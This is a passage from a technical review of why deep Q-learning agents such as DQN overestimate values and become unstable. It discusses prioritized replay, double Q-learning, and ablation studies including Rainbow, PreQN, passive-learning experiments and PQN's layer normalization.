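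Whatever the cause, the result counts against the view that DQN is unstable because its network is too small to represent the right values. It also shows that the effect of network size depends on how the target is computed, since the increase largely disappeared with double Q-learning.

### Stronger prioritization

Prioritized replay raised the soft-divergence rate for every kind of target. Between the weakest and strongest prioritization, the rate rose from 52% to 77% with Q-learning and from 2% to 23% with double Q-learning. Leaving out the correction for frequent sampling raised the rate by up to 10 percentage points, mostly when α was 1 or 2.

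Prioritization raised the rate by 21 percentage points for double Q-learning, nearly as much as the 25 points for plain Q-learning. Choosing actions with a different network and taking values from an older copy lowered the rate overall but did not protect the estimates from strongly skewed sampling of training data. Van Hasselt and colleagues see this as evidence that the triad still matters after both changes.

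The 2% figure is closer to ordinary practice than the overall rate of 10%. Four of the seven replay settings had an α of 1 or 2, so heavily prioritized runs dominate the overall average. The 2% figure still averages over all network sizes and all three values of n. If all of those soft divergences had occurred with one-step targets, the rate for one-step double Q-learning with uniform replay would have been about 6%. The paper breaks down its rates by target type and only one other setting at a time, so it doesn't give a rate for the combination closest to ordinary DQN.

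Strong prioritization makes the data off-policy and also favours the transitions with the largest errors. When a group of estimates starts to grow, its errors usually grow too, so the agent trains on those transitions repeatedly, which could speed up the growth. The agent also sees less varied data, which could increase overfitting and therefore the errors that the maximum selects from. The 21 and 25 points therefore combine several effects. A cleaner test would move the sampling away from the current policy without favouring large errors.

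In the sweep, prioritization exponents (α) of 1 and 2 coincided with very high value estimates and lower scores. Moderate prioritization can still improve play. In *Prioritized Experience Replay*, adding it to Double DQN substantially improved scores in most of 57 games.

### High estimates and low scores

To compare stability with performance, the researchers plotted each setting's median human-normalized score over the 57 games against its median largest estimate. Experiments that stayed below 100 had good scores more often. Those above 100 often had both impossible values and poor scores. Training curves for Alien and Ms. Pac-Man show the same association between high estimates and low returns early in training.

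The association alone doesn't show that the high estimates caused the low scores, because the settings that gave lower estimates could also help the agent in other ways. Ten-step targets, for example, carry information about a reward back to earlier states in fewer updates. That would speed up learning even in a table whose estimates never diverge, and the advantage would be easier to see in short runs. The best evidence for a direct effect would come from comparing runs that had identical settings but differed in whether they soft-diverged. Van Hasselt and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

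Network size is an exception to the pattern. The large and extra-large networks scored best in the sweep, but under plain Q-learning they also produced impossible value estimates most often. Their extra capacity apparently helped the agent more than the additional soft divergence hurt it.

Some individual Q-learning experiments were also exceptions, with value estimates of around 1,000 and reasonably good scores. The researchers infer that these networks overestimated action values but roughly preserved the ranking of the actions.

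The best setting in the sweep is the most striking exception, because it used plain Q-learning targets, the kind with the highest soft-divergence rate overall. These targets use neither a target network nor any correction for overestimation. The setting combined them with ten-step returns, the large network and uniform replay. Its median score across the games after 20 million frames was 75%. It scored 75% in Wizard of Wor and 26% in Asterix, the two games in which DQN's scores had collapsed in the 2015 comparison.

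An agent with ten-step returns and uniform sampling could thus learn well for 20 million frames without either remedy. Target networks also slow learning, because new information about rewards has to wait for the next refresh before it can spread further. This delay matters a lot in short runs, which also leave less time for a slowly growing error to do damage. For example, a run in the sweep would have ended before the decline that Anschel and colleagues saw in DQN's Asterix score.

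The scoring method could also hide a collapse within the 20 million frames. For each game, the researchers took the highest average return over 50 episodes at any point in the run, so an agent that peaked early and then failed would keep its peak score. And because this setting was the best of 336, luck probably raised its measured score, for the same reason that the maximum of several noisy Q-values tends to be too high.

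## Experiments that remove one suspected cause at a time

Every setting in the 2018 sweep combined bootstrapping, off-policy data and a neural network. Other researchers have removed one suspected cause of instability, or one of the usual safeguards, and kept most of the agent the same. Removing a safeguard shows how much it matters only if no other part of the agent has the same effect.

### Rainbow without double Q-learning

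In *Rainbow*, Hessel, Modayil and colleagues (2017) added six extensions to DQN and then removed them one at a time. The extensions were double Q-learning, prioritized replay, three-step targets, noisy weights for exploration, a "dueling" network that estimates the value of a state separately from the advantages of its actions, and a distributional output that predicts the probability of each possible return instead of only the average. They trained each version on 57 Atari games.

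The full agent reached a median score of 223% with idle starts. Removing prioritized replay or three-step targets lowered it a lot. Removing double Q-learning barely changed the median, but it helped in some games and hurt in others.

Hessel and colleagues suggest that the limited range of Rainbow's distributional output counteracts Q-learning's upward bias. Rainbow assigns probabilities to 51 fixed returns between −10 and 10, and a Q-value is the average of these returns weighted by their probabilities, so no Q-value can exceed 10. When the researchers compared predictions with the discounted returns that the agents collected, the returns were often above 10, so the agents underestimated them. Hessel and colleagues also suggest that double Q-learning might matter more with a wider range.

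Without double Q-learning, Rainbow could still overestimate a state worth 2, but not produce an estimate of 250. Its three-step targets also cut the accumulated maximization bias to about a third. The ablation therefore shows that double Q-learning adds little to an agent with these other protections. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of double Q-learning in DQN, which has neither protection.

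The version without the distributional output has no limit of 10 on its value estimates but still uses double Q-learning. It kept up with the full agent for 40 million frames and then fell behind. No version lacked both protections, so the study can't show whether the agent could do without either one only because it still had the other.

*Solving Continuous Control via Q-learning* (2022) later reported a similar result on simulated robots with discretized actions. Removing double Q-learning, prioritized replay or multi-step targets usually made little difference to the final reward, though double Q-learning helped on the difficult Humanoid task.

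### Cancelling generalization within a batch

Achiam and colleagues designed PreQN to control generalization between state-action pairs. Suppose that updating either of two pairs changes the other's value by 80% as much as its own. The first value is 1 too low and the second is correct. An ordinary update with step size α raises the first by α and the second by 0.8α, making the second too high. PreQN replaces the errors of 1 and 0 with 2.78 and −2.22, so that after generalization the first value rises by α and the second doesn't change. PreQN then shortens the step until the actual value changes across the batch are nearly aligned with the intended ones.

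PreQN learned stably on five simulated robot tasks with continuous actions, tested with seven random seeds. It had no target network, only one value function, and used plain gradient steps instead of Adam. It performed comparably to two standard algorithms, TD3 and SAC, doing better on some tasks, including Swimmer and Ant, and worse on others, including Hopper. PreQN still bootstrapped from off-policy data, so doing this doesn't require a target network when something else restrains generalization.

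PreQN's stability also depended on the network. The successful version used sine functions in its hidden units, but with the more common ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, PreQN sometimes diverged. Lowering the learning rate stopped the divergence but reduced performance. Measurements on untrained networks fit the generalization explanation. Updating one state-action pair affected other pairs, relative to its effect on itself, and this relative effect was commonly strongest in ReLU networks. Switching TD3 from ReLU to sine units made its updates move values more accurately towards their targets, but generally made it perform worse. Achiam and colleagues hadn't retuned TD3's settings for sine units.

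PreQN can't remove all harmful generalization because it corrects only for pairs in the current batch. In the two-state example, when a batch contains only s1, PreQN has nothing to cancel, so it makes the ordinary update and w still grows by 9.8% each time.

### Learning from another agent's data

In an ordinary run, changing how a network learns also changes the data it collects. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separated these two effects by training pairs of Double DQN agents. The active agent plays and fills the replay buffer. The passive agent starts from different random weights and trains on the same batches in the same order, but plays only when the researchers test it.

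Across 57 Atari games, the passive agents generally failed to learn from data that were good enough for the active agents to learn from. After 100 million steps, the active and passive agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of states on average. In about 12 games, the passive network greatly overestimated some values, and the error kept growing.

To find out whether these overestimates caused the failure, the researchers changed which network chose the next action in the passive agent's targets and which one valued it:

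| Chooses the next action | Values the next action | Passive network's values compared with the active network's |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | Passive | Higher |
| Passive | Active | About the same |
| Active | Passive | Lower |
| Active | Active | About the same |

In all four cases, the passive agent scored well below the active one except in the easiest games, such as Pong. In the last case, both networks trained on identical targets, and the active agent learned to play well from them. Ostrovski and colleagues conclude that bootstrapping amplifies the problem but doesn't cause it.

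In a second experiment, the researchers trained an agent normally until it had a good policy, froze it, and continued training an exact copy on the data that the frozen agent produced. The copy's score collapsed in all but the easiest games. It also collapsed when the copy learned with SARSA, which uses the value of the action that the frozen agent took next instead of the maximum value over all actions. SARSA can still have some upward bias because the frozen agent mostly takes the highest-valued action. But the score also collapsed when the copy learned to predict the observed returns, which involves neither bootstrapping nor a maximum, so neither the deadly triad nor maximization bias can explain that collapse.

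The remaining explanation is poor generalization to actions that rarely appear in the data. Suppose the usual action is worth 5 and another is worth 4. Training keeps the first estimate close to 5. If changes in the shared layers push the second estimate up to 5.1, almost no data will correct it, and the greedy policy switches to the worse action. If the agent that plays has 18 actions and explores with ε = 0.01, it takes any particular non-greedy action about once in 1,800 visits. The average error on the data can therefore keep falling while the policy gets worse, as happened when the copies learned to predict returns.

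Other interventions support this explanation:

- **More random actions.** The gap narrowed when the active agent explored more, but sticky actions, which add randomness to the game without adding untried actions to the data, had no substantial effect.
- **Some of its own experience.** When 10–20% of the passive agent's data came from its own play, the gap shrank substantially. At 50% it disappeared.
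- **Less to learn passively.** When the two agents shared every layer except the last, the passive one performed as well as the active one.
- **A different optimizer.** Adam improved both agents but left the gap between them about the same.

DQN normally learns from its own play, so these failures overstate its difficulties. If it overvalues a bad action, it will usually try that action and collect the data needed to correct the estimate, though its score can fall in the meantime. The drops and quick recoveries that Anschel and colleagues saw in Breakout would fit this pattern, although they didn't test for it.

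### Many updates on a few transitions

Extra updates on the same data made the passive agents worse. In *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024) studied why such updates can also harm an agent that collects its own data. They used SAC on a simple task in which a simulated finger spins an object. After collecting 1,000 random transitions, they made 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 updates before the agent collected more data.

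With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, no true value could exceed 100. The estimates started at a reasonable level and then grew drastically, even for the state-action pairs in the data. Ordinary overfitting wouldn't produce these errors, because an overfitted network should be accurate on its training data. More updates led to larger estimates and a longer delay before the agent learned the task.

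SAC already takes the lower value from two networks when it computes a target, which counteracts overestimation. Since the values diverged anyway, Hussing and colleagues looked for causes beyond maximization bias and tried several changes during the initial updates:

| Change | Effect on the growth in values |
|---|---|
| Keep the policy's actions close to those in the data | Much less growth, but some remained |
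| Weight decay or dropout, two standard forms of regularization | Somewhat less growth |
| Scale the last hidden layer's output to a length of 1 | Divergence stopped |

The first result suggests that the growth starts with overvalued actions that are missing from the data. The researchers suspect that Adam then accelerates the growth by carrying part of each update into later ones. Their evidence for Adam's role is preliminary and consists of a rise in its running average of squared gradients along with the values.

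The scaling divides the features, which are the outputs of the last hidden layer, by their length. The Q-value is a weighted sum of these features. Features of 3 and 4, for example, have a length of 5 and become 0.6 and 0.8. In the two-state example, the features 1 and 2 both become 1. An update of s1 then changes the values of both states equally, instead of changing the value of s2 twice as much, and w shrinks. More generally, if only the last layer changes, an update for one pair can't raise another pair's value by more than it raises its own. In the earlier example with a missing action, this keeps the generalization factor k at or below 1, so the initial error can become much larger but can't grow without limit.

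Similar divergence occurred in normal training with 32 updates per step, and not only at the beginning. DQN makes one update every four steps, 128 times fewer, so these experiments don't show how often the same process affects it. Scaling the features significantly improved SAC on a standard set of robot tasks with 8 or 32 updates per step.

The researchers also tried scaled features with a single value network, instead of taking the lower estimate from two. This helped on a hopping task but made learning unstable on some others. They conclude that maximization bias and value growth caused by optimization are probably separate problems that both need attention.

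### Normalization in place of a target network

Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024) tested a related idea on Atari with PQN, the algorithm in *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*. PQN uses layer normalization, which subtracts the average of a layer's outputs from each output and divides the result by their standard deviation. It has no target network and no correction for overestimation. It plays many copies of a game in parallel and trains on the new data instead of keeping a large replay buffer.

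They also proved that normalization limits the damage from off-policy data. Imagine changing the last layer's weights by a total length of 1 in some direction. Let x be the resulting change in the current pair's value and y the change in the next pair's value. The update tends to reduce errors in that direction if the average of

γxy − x²

is negative. With on-policy data, y² is on average no larger than x², so the condition holds. With off-policy data, y can be much larger than x. But for any given y, the expression is highest when x = γy/2, where it equals γ²y²/4. Layer normalization keeps y from exceeding 1 in the simplest case, so at γ = 0.99 the expression can't exceed 0.245, whichever policy produced the data. A slightly stronger pull of the last layer's weights towards zero makes the total negative.

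The full proof assumes that the weights stay within a bounded region and shows that the other terms become negligible in a sufficiently wide network. It guarantees convergence but not accurate values. In Baird's example, most of the stability came from layer normalization, and weight regularization made little difference by itself. PQN worked on Atari without it.

Gallici and colleagues then changed parts of PQN on ten Atari games, with three seeds each. Layer normalization improved scores significantly, and so did mixing targets that use different numbers of real rewards. In the best setting, targets used just under three rewards on average before bootstrapping, and one-step targets did much worse. By the earlier formula for accumulated bias, this mixture reduces the long-run maximization bias from 99c to about 35c, so the longer targets could explain some of PQN's stability.

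Adding a replay buffer of a million transitions left the final score unchanged but made training take about six times as long. Data from older policies therefore did no lasting harm in this normalized network. PQN also matched Rainbow's median score on all 57 games, though it needed somewhat more play. It uses plain Q-learning targets, the type that led to soft divergence most often in the 2018 sweep. Atari training can therefore succeed even when it combines a neural network, bootstrapping and an uncorrected maximum. However, the ablations compare scores, so they don't show whether removing normalization made the values explode or only slowed learning.

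*Deep Q-Learning with Gradient Target Tracking* (2025) describes two earlier DQN variants that also do without target networks. DeepMellow changes the formula for the target and learns faster without a separate network. FR-DQN computes targets with the current network but penalizes it when its predictions move too far from those of a saved copy, so an older network still helps stabilize learning. *Hadamax Encoding* (2025) builds on PQN and changes the part of the network that processes the screen.

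*The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning* (2026) treats each interval between target network updates as a separate attempt to fit a fixed set of targets. *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (2026) analyses convergence when the target network changes either periodically or gradually.

### Feedback from rewards, noisy choices and uneven weights

In *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, Chen and colleagues attribute instability to three interacting causes: a feedback loop after rewards, noise that changes which action looks best, and a few weights growing much larger than the rest.

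In the feedback loop described earlier, a reward raises the value of an action in s and, through shared weights, in s' as well, so the maximum in the target tends to select that action again. If the two values rise together, each round replaces Q with r + γQ. The agent trains on the sign of each reward, so r can't exceed 1. For r = 1 and γ = 0.99, a value that starts at 0 reaches 9.6 after 10 rounds and 63 after 100, and it approaches r/(1 − γ) = 100. The loop could make an estimate far too high, but it can't by itself raise one above 100. That would require something else, such as maximization bias or generalization that raises the value in s' by more than the value in s.

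As evidence for the loop, Chen and colleagues counted how often the action with the highest estimated value in s' was the one the agent had just taken in s. In the game Alien, this happened consistently more often than the 1.8 times per batch of 32 expected if all 18 actions were equally likely. But repeating an action is often correct, for example when moving along a corridor. Comparing transitions with and without rewards would have been a better test, since the loop requires a reward.

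Their second cause doesn't require upward bias. If one action is better than another by 0.1 and each estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 0.5, the agent picks the worse action about 44% of the time. Averaging 16 independent networks would reduce this to 29%. To measure the third cause, the researchers divided the largest weight in a layer by the 99th percentile of the weights' absolute values. This "spike ratio" rose with more updates per step, mainly in the layers after the image encoder.

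The complete algorithm averages 16 networks, caps the targets, keeps the target from repeating an action that has just earned a reward, and resets layers with high spike ratios. On Atari-100K, a benchmark of 26 games with only 100,000 steps of play in each, it had the highest median score among the methods compared. That result doesn't show which of these remedies mattered, but the researchers also ran ablations on Alien, Amidar, Bank Heist and Breakout.

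These ablations give the broadest support to the claim about noisy choices. Scores generally rose as the number of networks increased from 2 to 16, although Breakout's results were less regular. However, adding networks should also reduce maximization bias. The published algorithm randomly selects which network chooses an action and which one values it, so the same network can do both. This happens on average for half of the targets with two networks and one-sixteenth with 16.

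The evidence for the reward loop comes mainly from Alien, the only one of the four games where forbidding the repeated action clearly improved the score. In the others the difference was small, and the agent sometimes did slightly better without the rule. Chen and colleagues suggest that Alien's frequent rewards make the loop more harmful there. But the rule replaces an action that looks best with another when the target is computed, which tends to lower the target whatever had inflated the first action's value. (The target can also rise, because a different network may value the replacement action more highly.) The rule could therefore have helped by reducing overestimation from any source.

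Resetting layers also clearly helped only in Alien. More updates per step raised the spike ratio, so they should have lowered scores consistently if uneven weights were the main problem. Instead, scores in Bank Heist kept rising up to eight updates per step, scores in Alien and Amidar rose with moderate increases, and scores in Breakout were highest with few updates.
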